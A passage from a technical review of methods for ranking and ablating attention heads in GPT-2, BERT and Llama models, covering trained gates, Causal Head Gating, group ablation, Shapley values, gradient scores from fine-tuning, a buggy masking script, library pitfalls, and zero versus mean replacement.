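The method produces a separate set of heads for each $K$, though, and a smaller set need not be contained in a larger one. For example, one all-round head may be the best single choice, while two specialists together do better than the all-round head paired with either of them. A masking curve built from these sets would show how well the model can do with $K$ heads, but it would not follow a single ranking.

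The straight-through estimator is a simpler way to get exactly $K$ heads. In Li and colleagues' tests, where the model's weights were training too, it did about as well as their own method until fewer than a sixth of the heads remained. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used it with frozen models and wrote the mask as

$$m_h=\mathrm{hard}(s_h)+s_h-\mathrm{stopgrad}(s_h)$$

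where $s_h$ is a trainable score between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{hard}(s_h)$ is 1 for the top $K$ scores and 0 for the rest. In the forward pass the last two terms cancel, which leaves a strict 0 or 1. In the backward pass the software treats the first and last terms as constants, so the gradient reaches $s_h$ as if the mask were smooth.

Zou and colleagues wanted to find the heads that determine whether a model reports a disturbance that researchers have added to its internal state. They trained masks to choose 32 heads from a band of middle layers, then replaced those heads' outputs with their outputs from a run with or without the disturbance, rather than with zeros. On validation data, the trained masks had clearly larger effects than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. They also trained one mask to trigger reports and another to suppress them. The two shared 16 to 18 of their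 32 heads, depending on the model, compared with the 5 to 8 expected by chance.

Some searches look for heads to switch off instead of heads to keep. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), training closes gates until the model prefers its natural answer over a sentence from the prompt, and a penalty keeps the number of closed gates small. If heads A and B can substitute for each other, the smallest set to keep needs only one of them, but the smallest set to remove must include both.

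### Causal Head Gating

An open gate on a frozen model is ambiguous. The head may be important, or it may have so little effect that training never had a reason to close the gate. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, separate the two cases by fitting the gates under opposite pressures. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_{h}\sigma^{-1}(g_h)$$

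The first term is the negative log probability of the correct text $y$ after prompt $x$, with gates $G$ in place. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ converts each gate from the range between 0 and 1 to an unbounded number. Nam and colleagues clip that number so that the second term only nudges the gates and prediction dominates. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the gates with $\lambda=0$, so that only prediction matters.
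2. Starting from those gates, fit again with $\lambda>0$, which pushes gates towards 1. The result is $G^+$.
3. Starting again from the gates of step 1, fit with $\lambda<0$, which pushes gates towards 0. The result is $G^-$.

A head's two gate values then determine its role. The example values in this table are invented:

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: removal hurts | High | High | $G^-$ | 0.95 and 0.90 give 0.90 |
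| Interfering: removal helps | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ | 0.05 and 0.02 give 0.95 |
| Irrelevant: removal changes little | High | Low | $G^+\times(1-G^-)$ | 0.97 and 0.04 give 0.93 |

Causal Head Gating calls a head "irrelevant" if the model can do without it given the other open gates. If heads A and B are identical, pressure towards 1 leaves both gates open, but pressure towards 0 closes only one because the other head is still needed. The method would therefore label one head facilitating and the other irrelevant, and another fit could swap the labels.

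Nam and colleagues tested the method on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using syntax, commonsense questions and mathematics. They first checked whether the roles predict the effects of removal. Starting from the gates in $G^+$, they set the heads' gates to 1 or 0 in order of each score and compared the log probability of the correct text. Removing facilitating heads lowered this probability, removing irrelevant heads barely changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it until none were left.

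This test is fairly easy to pass because the gates in $G^+$ produced the interference scores, and a successful fit should close a gate only if opening it makes prediction worse. The test confirms that the scores describe the gated model, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of removing the same heads from the original model, where every other gate is fully open.

The shares of heads with a score of at least 0.5 depended strongly on the task:

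| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% |

Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of mathematics. The mathematics answers are also worked solutions that mix English, reasoning steps and formulas, so the loss covers many kinds of prediction and more heads can affect it. If this variety is part of the reason, ranking heads by log perplexity over general text should also identify many useful heads.

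In a variant of the method, Nam and colleagues trained a single set of gates to preserve one version of a task and destroy another. For example, a prompt can get a model to form plurals by giving it either instructions or ten examples. Gates trained on five other tasks to preserve learning from examples and destroy instruction following lowered accuracy on plurals from 98% to 92% with examples, and from 98% to 0% with instructions. Gates trained to do the reverse lowered accuracy with examples to 0%, but they also lowered accuracy with instructions, which they were meant to preserve, from 98% to 21%.

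### The same fit with different seeds

Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds, and the roles turned out to be unstable. Over all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one seed. Far fewer had the same role every time. The ranges below cover the four models:

| Task | Facilitating in at least one seed | Facilitating in every seed |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 67.9–72.8% | 0.7–1.5% |
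| Commonsense | 56.6–75.4% | 3.0–18.7% |
| Mathematics | 74.4–81.1% | 18.3–38.3% |

For commonsense questions, three of the four models were below 5% in the last column, and the largest reached 18.7%. Hardly any heads interfered in every seed; the highest share was 1.3%, for mathematics in one model.

In the syntax results, about 70% of heads are facilitating in at least one of the ten seeds, and about 1% are facilitating in all ten. These figures are closer to what chance would produce than to perfect agreement between seeds. If a random 26% of heads were facilitating in each seed, about 95% would be facilitating at least once and practically none every time. With perfect agreement, both figures would be about 26%.

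Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are on. Substitutes like A and B would produce this pattern on a large scale. Some of the variation could also come from fits that stop before reaching the best gates, and the seed results alone don't separate the two explanations.

Either way, one fit doesn't give a reliable ranking. Counting how often each head is facilitating over many seeds would be fairer, and would give A and B about 50% each. Nam and colleagues did something similar when they compared their scores with causal mediation analysis, which swaps head outputs between matched prompts to find the heads behind a particular behaviour. They took each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 fits. The heads that mediation analysis identified scored significantly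 higher than the rest.

### Gates on a frozen GPT-2 XL

In 2026, gates reached the largest GPT-2. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, wanted to know whether GPT-2 XL would recite less of its training text with fewer heads. They froze the model and trained a strict 0-or-1 gate for each of its 1,200 heads with the straight-through estimator. Their loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}-\log r\bigr)+\lambda\sum_h\sigma(\alpha_h)$$

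where $\alpha_h$ is the trainable number behind each gate and $r$ is the largest acceptable ratio of the new perplexity to the old one. They set $r$ to 1. The first term is then 0 whenever the gated model predicts a batch at least as well as the full model, and only the price $\lambda$ acts, so gates keep closing until prediction suffers.

They trained one mask on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and another on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They then measured perplexity on separate text from the same benchmark. The random controls are averages over five draws, and the log perplexities are calculated from the perplexities:

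| Text | Heads removed | Heads left | Perplexity | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | None | 1,200 | 10.08 | 2.31 |
| WikiText-103 | By trained gates | 471 | 9.16 | 2.21 |
| WikiText-103 | At random | 471 | 146.82 | 4.99 |
| LAMBADA | None | 1,200 | 25.97 | 3.26 |
| LAMBADA | By trained gates | 642 | 25.09 | 3.22 |
| LAMBADA | At random | 642 | 91.38 | 4.52 |

With 729 of its 1,200 heads removed, GPT-2 XL predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than the full model did, while removing the same number at random multiplied perplexity by almost 15. One very bad draw can dominate an average of perplexities, but the gap is so large that the choice of heads clearly matters. The full model continued 5,590 passages word for word from a 16-token prompt, and it recited only 315 of them with the WikiText mask.

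Some of the 729 removed heads may help only with other kinds of text, even though removing them improved results on Wikipedia, because training chose which of the 1,200 heads to keep to suit Wikipedia articles. The two benchmarks led to different sets of heads, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report perplexity for each mask only on the benchmark that produced it. The mask also only divides the heads into 471 to keep and 729 to remove, without ranking the heads within either group.

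### Removing random groups

Group ablation needs no gradients. If exactly one of eight heads matters, testing each head alone takes up to eight runs, but removing heads in groups can identify it in three. The first run removes heads 5 to 8, the second removes 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the third removes 2, 4, 6 and 8. If prediction gets worse in the first and third runs but not in the second, head 6 is the one that matters.

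Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to models with 512 to 1,920 heads. They zero random groups of heads, usually 1 to 5% of the total, and record the model's accuracy each time. Then they estimate every head's effect at once with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most estimates to zero:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\ \frac{1}{2M}\bigl\lVert y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\bigr\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

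Here $y$ holds the accuracies from $M$ runs, $\Phi$ records which heads were off in each run, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of removing head $j$. The heads with the most negative estimates matter most. Bair and colleagues got more stable results when they turned each head off in about the same number of runs.

The method assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for the task, so the number of runs grows with $k\log(N/k)$ instead of $N$, where $k$ is the number of important heads and $N$ is the total. Additivity means that the effect of removing a group of heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects. The regression treats everything else as noise.

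Bair and colleagues compared three ways to find five important heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024. The greedy search removes the most damaging head, tests all the others again and repeats this until it has five. The table shows how many points the score fell after removing the five heads that each method found:

| Task | Greedy search, 5,120 runs | Each head alone, 1,024 runs | Group ablation |
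|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100 runs) |
| Writing code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200 runs) |
| Swearing on request | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200 runs) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100 runs) |

Group ablation did about as well as testing each head alone, or better, on every task except rhyming. Its effects were also specific to the task and the heads removed. Averaged over several seeds, removing the five mathematics heads lowered school mathematics scores by 40.6 points and general benchmark scores by only 1.0, while removing five random heads lowered mathematics scores by 6.0 points.

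The saving is smaller than it looks from the run counts, because Bair and colleagues first searched over the number of runs and the size of the groups. Their recommended starting grid combines 100, 200 and 300 runs with three group sizes. That adds up to 1,800 runs if none are reused, more than it takes to test all 1,024 heads one by one.

Group ablation also finds the top few heads much better than it ranks the rest. With 300 runs, it recovered two thirds of the top 2 mathematics heads identified by removing heads one at a time, about half of the top 5 and 27% of the top 10. Two heads account for most of the damage on this task, and the differences between the others are probably too small to measure. The sparsity assumption looks doubtful for log perplexity on general text, since the trained gates on GPT-2 XL left 471 heads open. In GPT-2 small, a group containing 1% of the heads has one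 or two heads, so the method would hardly differ from single-head removal.

Removing small groups of heads also reveals little about which heads can substitute for each other. If each run removes 2% of heads, a particular pair is off together in only about one run in 2,500. An earlier method, *ProxySPEX* (2025), estimates interactions directly. It zeroed random sets of heads within groups of three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and fitted decision trees to the results, so that one head's estimated effect could depend on which others were on. *ProxySPEX* then used the estimates to choose which heads to keep, and the pruned models answered more history questions correctly than models pruned with a plain Lasso or with the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the results in deeper layers.

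Bair and colleagues argue that their method doesn't need to model interactions between heads. With 300 runs, it lowered mathematics performance by 41.1 points, about as much as the 41.9 points *ProxySPEX* achieved with 500. But they limited *ProxySPEX* to a tenth of its original budget and to three layers, which contain the two dominant mathematics heads. When two heads account for most of the effect, a method can find them without modeling interactions. A masking curve removes dozens of heads, so it is closer to the pruning test, where modeling interactions did help.

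A head's Shapley value accounts for interactions by averaging the change in performance when the head joins a set of other heads, over all orders in which the heads could join. A and B would each get 0.2, because each makes a difference of 0.4 in the half of all orders where it comes before the other. The exact calculation for $N$ heads takes $2^N$ runs, so *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) uses a random sample of orders and stops each one when fewer than half of the heads remain, which takes about 72 runs per order for GPT-2 small. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) follows the same procedure and stops sampling a head once the sign of its value is clear. This saves runs when separating helpful heads from harmful ones, but makes the ranking among helpful heads less precise.

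### What the numbers mean

The methods give different answers for A and B because they measure different things:

| Method | Cost | Interactions between heads | What the number describes | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | One forward and backward pass over the data | Ignored | Slope of the loss with all heads on | 0 each |
| Gates with a price or a fixed $K$ | One training run per price or $K$ | Included in the choice of set | Membership of one set that works | One open, one closed |
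| Causal Head Gating | Three fits per seed | Included in each fit | Whether the gate stays open under pressure | One facilitating, one irrelevant |
| Group ablation with Lasso | 100 to 400 runs per setting | Treated as noise | Effect with a few other heads off | Usually 0 each |
| Shapley values | About half as many runs as heads, per order | Averaged | Average effect over many sets | 0.2 each |

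Training gates takes little compute for a large model. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained theirs for 1,000 steps on batches of 8 sequences, or 8,000 sequences in all. By comparison, removing each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads in turn and testing each removal on 100 sequences would take 120,000 forward passes. Causal Head Gating adds one trainable number per head, and Nam and colleagues fitted it in minutes, although using ten seeds requires thirty fits.

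Gate values are less suitable for ranking heads, because pressure towards 0 or 1 moves most of them to the ends of the range. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Causal Head Gating to find heads behind confident wrong answers. It clips the pressure at $\pm4$ on the unbounded scale, so the pressure stops acting once a gate is below 0.018 or above 0.982. Small differences beyond those points probably reflect where the fit stopped more than they reflect the heads.

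Ren and colleagues nevertheless rank candidate heads by the larger of each head's two gate values and mask the top few. Facilitating and irrelevant heads both have a $G^+$ close to 1, so this ranking barely separates them. Ren and colleagues' formula for assigning roles also labels a head interfering when $G^+$ is high and $G^-$ is low, the pattern that Nam and colleagues call irrelevant. This doesn't affect the mask, because Ren and colleagues treat both roles alike, but it means that role counts in the two papers refer to different heads.

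## From 2020: rankings produced by fine-tuning

Computing a gradient score requires a loss, which should come from the task the ranking is meant to describe. With BERT, this requires fine-tuning. Pre-trained BERT has no output layer for judging film reviews, for example, so researchers add one with random weights. Until they train it, gradients that pass through it reveal little about which heads matter for the task. GPT-2 can already predict any text, so a researcher could score its heads on task text without further training.

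When GPT-2 is fine-tuned before its heads are ranked, the ranking describes the fine-tuned model. The weights adapt to the task, and heads that contributed little before may contribute more afterwards. A 2024 experiment, for example, took its ranking of GPT-2's heads from fine-tuning on descriptions of a picture. Using such a ranking to mask heads in the original GPT-2 assumes that both models depend on the same heads. Checking this by scoring the heads before and after fine-tuning takes little compute.

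### Three scores from one training run

A fine-tuning run can produce at least three different head scores, which are easy to confuse:

| Procedure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mask gradients after fine-tuning | How strongly the finished model's loss responds when a head is turned down |
| Mask gradients added up during fine-tuning | The same response, summed over every version of the model along the way |
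| Gradients or changes in a head's own weights | How much training the head could lower the loss, or how far training moved it |

Adding up mask gradients during training saves a separate scoring run, but it gives early batches more weight. When the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the gradient on that token's raw score (its value before the softmax) is −0.5. At a probability of 0.99 it is only −0.01. As training converges, later batches therefore add less and less to the sum, and the ranking partly describes a model that no longer exists. Two invented heads show how the order can change:

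| Head | Score early in training | Halfway | At the end | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The sum ranks C above D, although the finished model is five times as sensitive to D. Early scores may also be less informative, since Michel and colleagues found that the difference between important and unimportant heads grows during training. Dropout also adds noise to gradients collected during training, because it randomly sets some of the model's internal values to zero.

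In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) recomputed the score over the whole training set in every epoch and ranked heads by the final scores, so the ranking did not mix old and new versions of the model. They trained a transformer with 48 heads on each of 40 tabular datasets and then removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 heads, which gave 160 comparisons. Each comparison included six methods, because they removed heads in three orders (random, lowest scores first and highest scores first) from models trained with and without gates that followed the scores. Random removal worked best in 33 comparisons. Removing the lowest scores first worked best in 116, compared with about 53 expected by chance, since two of the six methods used that order.

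The third procedure measures something else entirely. Let $W_h$ be a head's block of the output projection and $G_h$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that block. Because changing the mask has the same effect as scaling the block, the mask gradient is

$$\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h=1}=\sum_{i,j}(W_h)_{ij}\,(G_h)_{ij}$$

If a head's weight block were just two numbers, (2, 0), and its gradient were (0, 0.5), the mask gradient would be 0. Turning the head down slightly would not change the loss, but training could still improve the head by changing its second weight. Another head with the same weights and a gradient of (0.1, 0) would have a mask gradient of 0.2, although its weight gradient would be only a fifth as large. The two scores would therefore rank the heads in opposite orders.

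Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, used weight gradients to decide which heads to train. They proved that if training takes infinitely small steps and updates only a set of heads $S$, the loss falls at a rate of

$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dt}=\left\lVert\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}\right\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_S$ stands for the weights of those heads. Heads with large weight gradients are thus the ones that lower the loss fastest at the start. This says nothing directly about the effect of removing them. Like signed mask gradients, weight gradients of the average loss also approach zero as training converges, so a ranking computed at that point would be mostly noise.

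Shi and colleagues tested their ranking by training only half of the heads in newer language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In one model, Qwen3-4B, training the top half raised accuracy on mathematics from 42.4% to 56.9%, and training the bottom half raised it to 50.8%. Training the top half gave better results in every model and task they compared. But training the bottom half still helped a lot, so a low rank on this score doesn't mean a head is useless.

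Their ranking also changed fairly little during training. After 200 to 600 steps, the top half still contained 72 to 95% of the heads it had at the start, compared with 50% expected by chance. The choice of when to score heads may therefore matter fairly little, though this evidence covers only weight gradients.

Legate, Aljundi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Optimal Hydra*, used a similar score to decide which heads to remove before fine-tuning a shared model on many separate devices. They started with the squared gradients of each head's query, key and value matrices, found that the value matrix dominated the total, and dropped the other two. Such a score favours heads that can adapt to the new data, which makes sense if training follows but is less suitable for a masking experiment, where the weights stay fixed.

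In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) measured how far BERT's weights moved after they removed some heads and fine-tuned the rest. When they removed whole layers of heads, the average change differed by less than 10% between any two remaining layers. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, may explain part of this. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a head with much larger gradients may not move much further than the others.

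### A scoring and masking script for GPT-2

A public script by the developer altsoph scores and masks heads in GPT-2. It adapts code that Hugging Face published for BERT and uses the gradient score from 2019. The script does no fine-tuning itself but loads a saved model, which can be the original GPT-2 or a fine-tuned copy. It then works as follows:

1. It creates a table of zeros for the scores, with one row per layer and one column per head. It also creates a head mask of ones and tells the software to track the mask's gradients.
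2. For each batch of text, by default a single sequence, it runs the model and computes log perplexity, which serves as the loss.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient of this loss with respect to every mask value.
4. The script adds the absolute values of these gradients to the table and counts the batch's tokens.
5. After the last batch, it divides the table by the total number of tokens.
6. Unless the user turns this off, it divides each layer's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. A second optional step rescales all scores to run from 0 to 1.
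7. It sorts the heads and prints their ranks. Rank 0 is the most important head.
8. If the user asks for masking, it sets the mask to 0 for the lowest-scoring 10% of all heads, which is 14 heads in GPT-2 small. It recomputes the loss and the scores with the new mask, then masks another 10%, and so on.
9. It stops when 1 divided by the loss falls below 90% of its original value, saves the last mask that passed and deletes the masked heads' weights.

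Dividing the scores by the number of tokens and rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1 don't affect the order of the heads, because both steps treat all heads alike, but normalizing the scores within each layer can change it.

The stopping rule lets the loss rise by a factor of 1/0.9, or 11%, but perplexity can rise by much more. If log perplexity starts at 3.0, it can reach 3.33, which takes perplexity from 20.1 to 28.0, a 40% increase. If log perplexity starts at 4.0, the rule allows a 56% increase in perplexity. The number of heads that "survive" therefore depends partly on how predictable the text is.

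Rescoring in every round also means that the heads may not be masked in the order of the printed ranking. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) argues for rescoring because removing a head changes the gradients of the others, which makes the old scores out of date. But rescoring doesn't help when two heads that can substitute for each other are both among the 14 masked in the same round. Rescoring also changes what the curve tests, from a fixed ranking to the whole procedure.

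A more serious error is that the script never resets the mask's gradient between batches, so PyTorch, the software it runs on, adds each new gradient to the stored one. After the third batch, for example, the script adds the absolute value of the sum of three gradients instead of the absolute value of the third. Gradients with opposite signs can then cancel, which taking absolute values was supposed to prevent.

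The two heads that illustrated cancellation in the 2019 score show the effect. One has slopes of −0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, and the other has a slope of −0.05 on every text. Suppose there are eight texts, so that the first head's slopes repeat once:

| Head | Correct total | Script's total |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes vary in sign | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Slope is always −0.05 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The first head should score six times as high as the second, but the script ranks it lower. The second head's advantage grows with more text because its running sum keeps growing. The totals also depend on the order of the texts, and the script shuffles them. Clearing the mask's gradient after each batch fixes the problem. Anyone reusing a ranking from this script should check whether it was produced with that fix.

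The script also computes the scores and measures the loss on the same text, and it has no random control. It is useful for finding a smaller model that still works on that text. To test a ranking, a researcher would need to add held-out text and random masks.

### Normalising scores by layer

Layer normalisation of scores has nothing to do with the layer normalisation inside GPT-2, which rescales the residual stream. Take two layers with two heads each. The raw scores are (3, 4) in the first layer and (0.3, 0.4) in the second. The square root of the sum of squares is 5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so both layers end up with the same scores:

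| Head | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Masking the two heads with the lowest raw scores would switch off all of layer 2, whereas using normalised scores would switch off one head in each layer.

Normalisation makes sense if gradients are larger in some layers for reasons unrelated to importance, and it makes the procedure less likely to remove every head in a layer early on. But if layer 2 really does matter ten times less, normalisation deletes that information. It also penalises layers whose heads are equally important. In GPT-2 small, each of the twelve heads in such a layer would get 0.29, however important they are, while a single dominant head in an unimportant layer would get close to 1.

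*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) describes a variant that divides each score by the sum of the scores in its layer, and another that divides by the sum over all layers. Only the per-layer version can change the ranking, because the other divides every score by the same number. Two rankings built from identical gradients can therefore differ, and a paper that doesn't report its normalisation is hard to reproduce.

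### Which heads survive in fine-tuned BERT

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) ran an early test of rankings from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks, five times per task with different random weights in the added output layer. They then normalised the scores by layer and masked the lowest-scoring heads, 10% at a time, along with the lowest-scoring feed-forward networks, rescoring after each round. They continued while the model kept at least 90% of its original performance.

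On eight of the tasks, an average of 67 to 95 of BERT's 144 heads survived. The ninth task gave unreliable results because its training and test data contain similar sentences with opposite labels. When Prasanna and colleagues masked heads but kept every feed-forward network, only 22% of heads survived, compared with about half when they masked both. They suggest that a model with fewer feed-forward networks has to rely more on its heads. Masking experiments on GPT-2 usually leave the feed-forward networks intact, so the 22% figure is more relevant to them.

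The surviving heads varied a lot between the five runs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the task. Their chart for one task, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, gives a more concrete picture:

| Heads, out of 144 | Observed | Expected by chance | With perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
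| Survived in all five runs | 31 | about 10 | 85 |
| Survived in some runs | 96 | about 132 | 0 |
| Survived in no run | 17 | about 2 | 59 |

The last two columns are calculated from the average of 85 surviving heads per run. Some heads consistently ranked at the top or bottom, but whether two thirds of the heads survived depended on the run. The likely reason, Prasanna and colleagues found, is that most heads had similarly low scores, so BERT could have lost any of them with about the same effect. Small differences between runs are then enough to reorder the middle of the ranking.

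The heads that survived every run may be a better basis for a ranking. For most tasks, the heads and feed-forward networks that survived every run held 10 to 26% of the model's weights, but a model made up of these alone lost only about 10 points on average.

Different tasks shared only slightly more surviving heads than expected by chance. The paraphrase and question tasks had 57 in common on average, while two unrelated sets of the same sizes would share about 53. By contrast, Shi and colleagues' rankings for mathematics, coding and instruction following had correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 with one another. But they computed all their rankings from the same starting weights, with no random output layer and no rounds of pruning to magnify small differences. Their raw scores may also reflect lasting differences in gradient size between layers, which normalisation would remove, so their more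 stable rankings aren't necessarily more accurate.

### What retraining hides

Prasanna and colleagues also built "bad" versions of BERT from the heads and feed-forward networks that had not survived pruning. They reset the weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tuned these smaller models again. The bad versions averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks, about the same as older non-transformer networks (0.66 and 0.68). On MultiNLI, they reached 80% accuracy. Randomly chosen parts of BERT mostly did about as well as the "good" parts.

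However, the bad models also included some surviving heads, because Prasanna and colleagues made them the same size as the good ones, which often contained more than half of the heads. On the question task, about 59 heads failed to survive in an average run, so a bad model with 85 heads had to include about 26 survivors. These survivors may account for much of the bad models' performance. Pre-training also helped, since models of the same size with random weights averaged only 0.52.

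Budhraja and colleagues dispensed with rankings and removed heads at random, then fine-tuned BERT for 10 epochs. Comparing their results on MultiNLI with the random control from Choi and colleagues, who pruned models that were already fine-tuned, shows how much retraining can repair:

| Share of heads removed at random | Fine-tuned after removal (Budhraja and colleagues) | Fine-tuned before removal (Choi and colleagues) |
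|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.7 | 84.6 |
| 10% | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| 30% | 82.9 | 75.2 |
| 50% | 83.0 | 67.3 |

The other differences between the two experiments are unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points. In Budhraja and colleagues' translation models, which had 144 heads and were trained for another 30 epochs, removing 60% of heads at random lowered BLEU by at most 0.15. Keeping just one head per layer in each part of the model lowered it by 1.0 to 1.6.

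They then compared keeping the important heads with removing them. With half the heads removed, the English-to-Russian model scored 29.01 BLEU when they kept more of the important heads and 29.35 when they removed more of them. With 75% removed, the scores were 28.48 and 28.35. Neither choice was consistently better, so they call the link between importance and prunability weak.

Their definition of importance was crude, though. They classed heads by layer, following Voita and colleagues' finding that some layers matter more than others, and chose heads at random within each layer. The experiment therefore shows that a head's layer is a poor guide to which heads a retrained model can do without, but it doesn't test scores for individual heads. However, in 14 of 16 comparisons, removing all heads from BERT's middle layers did more damage than removing them from the same number of layers at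 the top and bottom.

To find out which heads GPT-2 depends on, researchers must mask them while keeping the remaining weights fixed. Retraining instead tests whether a model without those heads can learn the task. A head could be essential in the first test and easy to replace in the second, because training can move its function elsewhere in the model. Retraining is the fairer test if the aim is a smaller model, and the choice of heads then seems to matter much less.

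### When the software ignores the mask

A masking experiment can also fail without any visible error. In Hugging Face's library, the "eager" attention setting calculates the attention weights step by step, so the software can multiply them by a head mask. The faster SDPA setting, which many models use by default, passes the whole calculation to a built-in PyTorch routine that doesn't accept a head mask.

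For a while, the library switched back to eager with a warning when a user supplied a head mask. Hugging Face's *Remove head mask in generative models*, a 2025 code change, removed this fallback from several models and added a note to their documentation that the library ignores a head mask under any setting except eager. With version 4 of the library, loading GPT-2 with `attn_implementation="eager"` is therefore safest.

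Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library dropped head masking, and the *Transformers v5 release notes* recommend that anyone who needs it stay on version 4. The notes also say that all models now accept additional named arguments, but they don't specify what happens if old code still passes a head mask. GPT-2's list of inputs in version 5.17 ends with a catch-all for other arguments, so passing a mask probably raises no error and has no effect.

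In that case, log perplexity would be the same however many heads the researcher tried to remove. The researcher could mistake the flat curve for evidence that GPT-2 doesn't need its heads. altsoph's script would crash during scoring, because a mask that isn't used in the calculation gets no gradient. But a program that loads a saved ranking and only measures log perplexity would run to the end. Old pruning code is more likely to fail visibly. In *ImportError for function find_pruneable_heads_and_indices*, oanoufa reported that a program stopped because version 5 no longer contained a function it needed.

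A few runs on one short text are enough to check that a mask works:

1. Measure log perplexity twice with no heads masked. The results should match. If they differ noticeably, dropout is probably still on after fine-tuning.
2. Mask every head. Log perplexity should rise sharply.
3. With every head still masked, replace an early token and compare the model's predictions at later positions. They should stay the same, because only attention heads carry information from one position to another. If they change, at least one head is still on.

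## From 2022: what a removed head's output is replaced with

Multiplying a head's output by zero removes it from the residual stream, but the later layers were trained with that output always present. Zeroing therefore deletes whatever information the head carried about the text and also gives later layers an input unlike any they had in training. Both effects can raise log perplexity, but only the first means that the model depended on the information.

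Wang, Variengien and colleagues raised this objection in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small. They called zero arbitrary because later layers may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant built into the model. Zeroing also gave them noisy results. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that zero can itself act as a strong signal where it is a very unusual value.

### A head with a steady output

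In an invented example, heads E and F each output a single number, and log perplexity rises by 0.02 times the square of any change in either number.

| Head | Output on four texts | Average output | Rise when zeroed | Rise when replaced with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5.1, 4.9, 5.1, 4.9 | 5 | 0.5002 | 0.0002 |
| F | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Zeroing each head's output makes E look 25 times as important as F, while replacing each output with its average makes F look 100 times as important as E. Later layers depend on the 5 from head E, but a constant could supply it because E's output hardly changes with the text.

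In this example, zeroing measures the average squared output, which has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[A^2]=(\mathbb{E}[A])^2+\mathrm{Var}(A)$$

Setting a head's output to zero raises perplexity partly by removing the head's steady output and partly by removing its variation between texts. Replacing the output with its average leaves only the effect of removing the variation.

The importance ranking of real heads in GPT-2 small also depends on what replaces their output. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues removed each head in turn while the model completed sentences like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". They replaced the head's output with zero, with its average over sentences like "If today is house, tomorrow is", or with its average over near-nonsense like "If dog is tree, her is". With either average, removing head 10.3 (layer 10, head 3, counting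 from 0) did the most damage. With zeros, heads 0.8 and 11.0 looked about as important as 10.3. With the average over the "house" sentences, most heads had almost no effect when removed.

Head 11.0 was also among the five most important heads when *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* zeroed each head on a word-copying task. The other four were all in the first two layers. Zeroing one of the five lowered the log probability of the right answer by an average of 0.41 in copying and by about 0.27 in arithmetic, where GPT-2 small got no answers right even before any head was zeroed. Removing a steady output would be expected to damage such different tasks, but neither experiment measured how steady these heads' outputs are, and the copying experiment did not try replacing them with averages.

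### Four replacements

To allow for other replacements, the head's term in the layer's sum becomes

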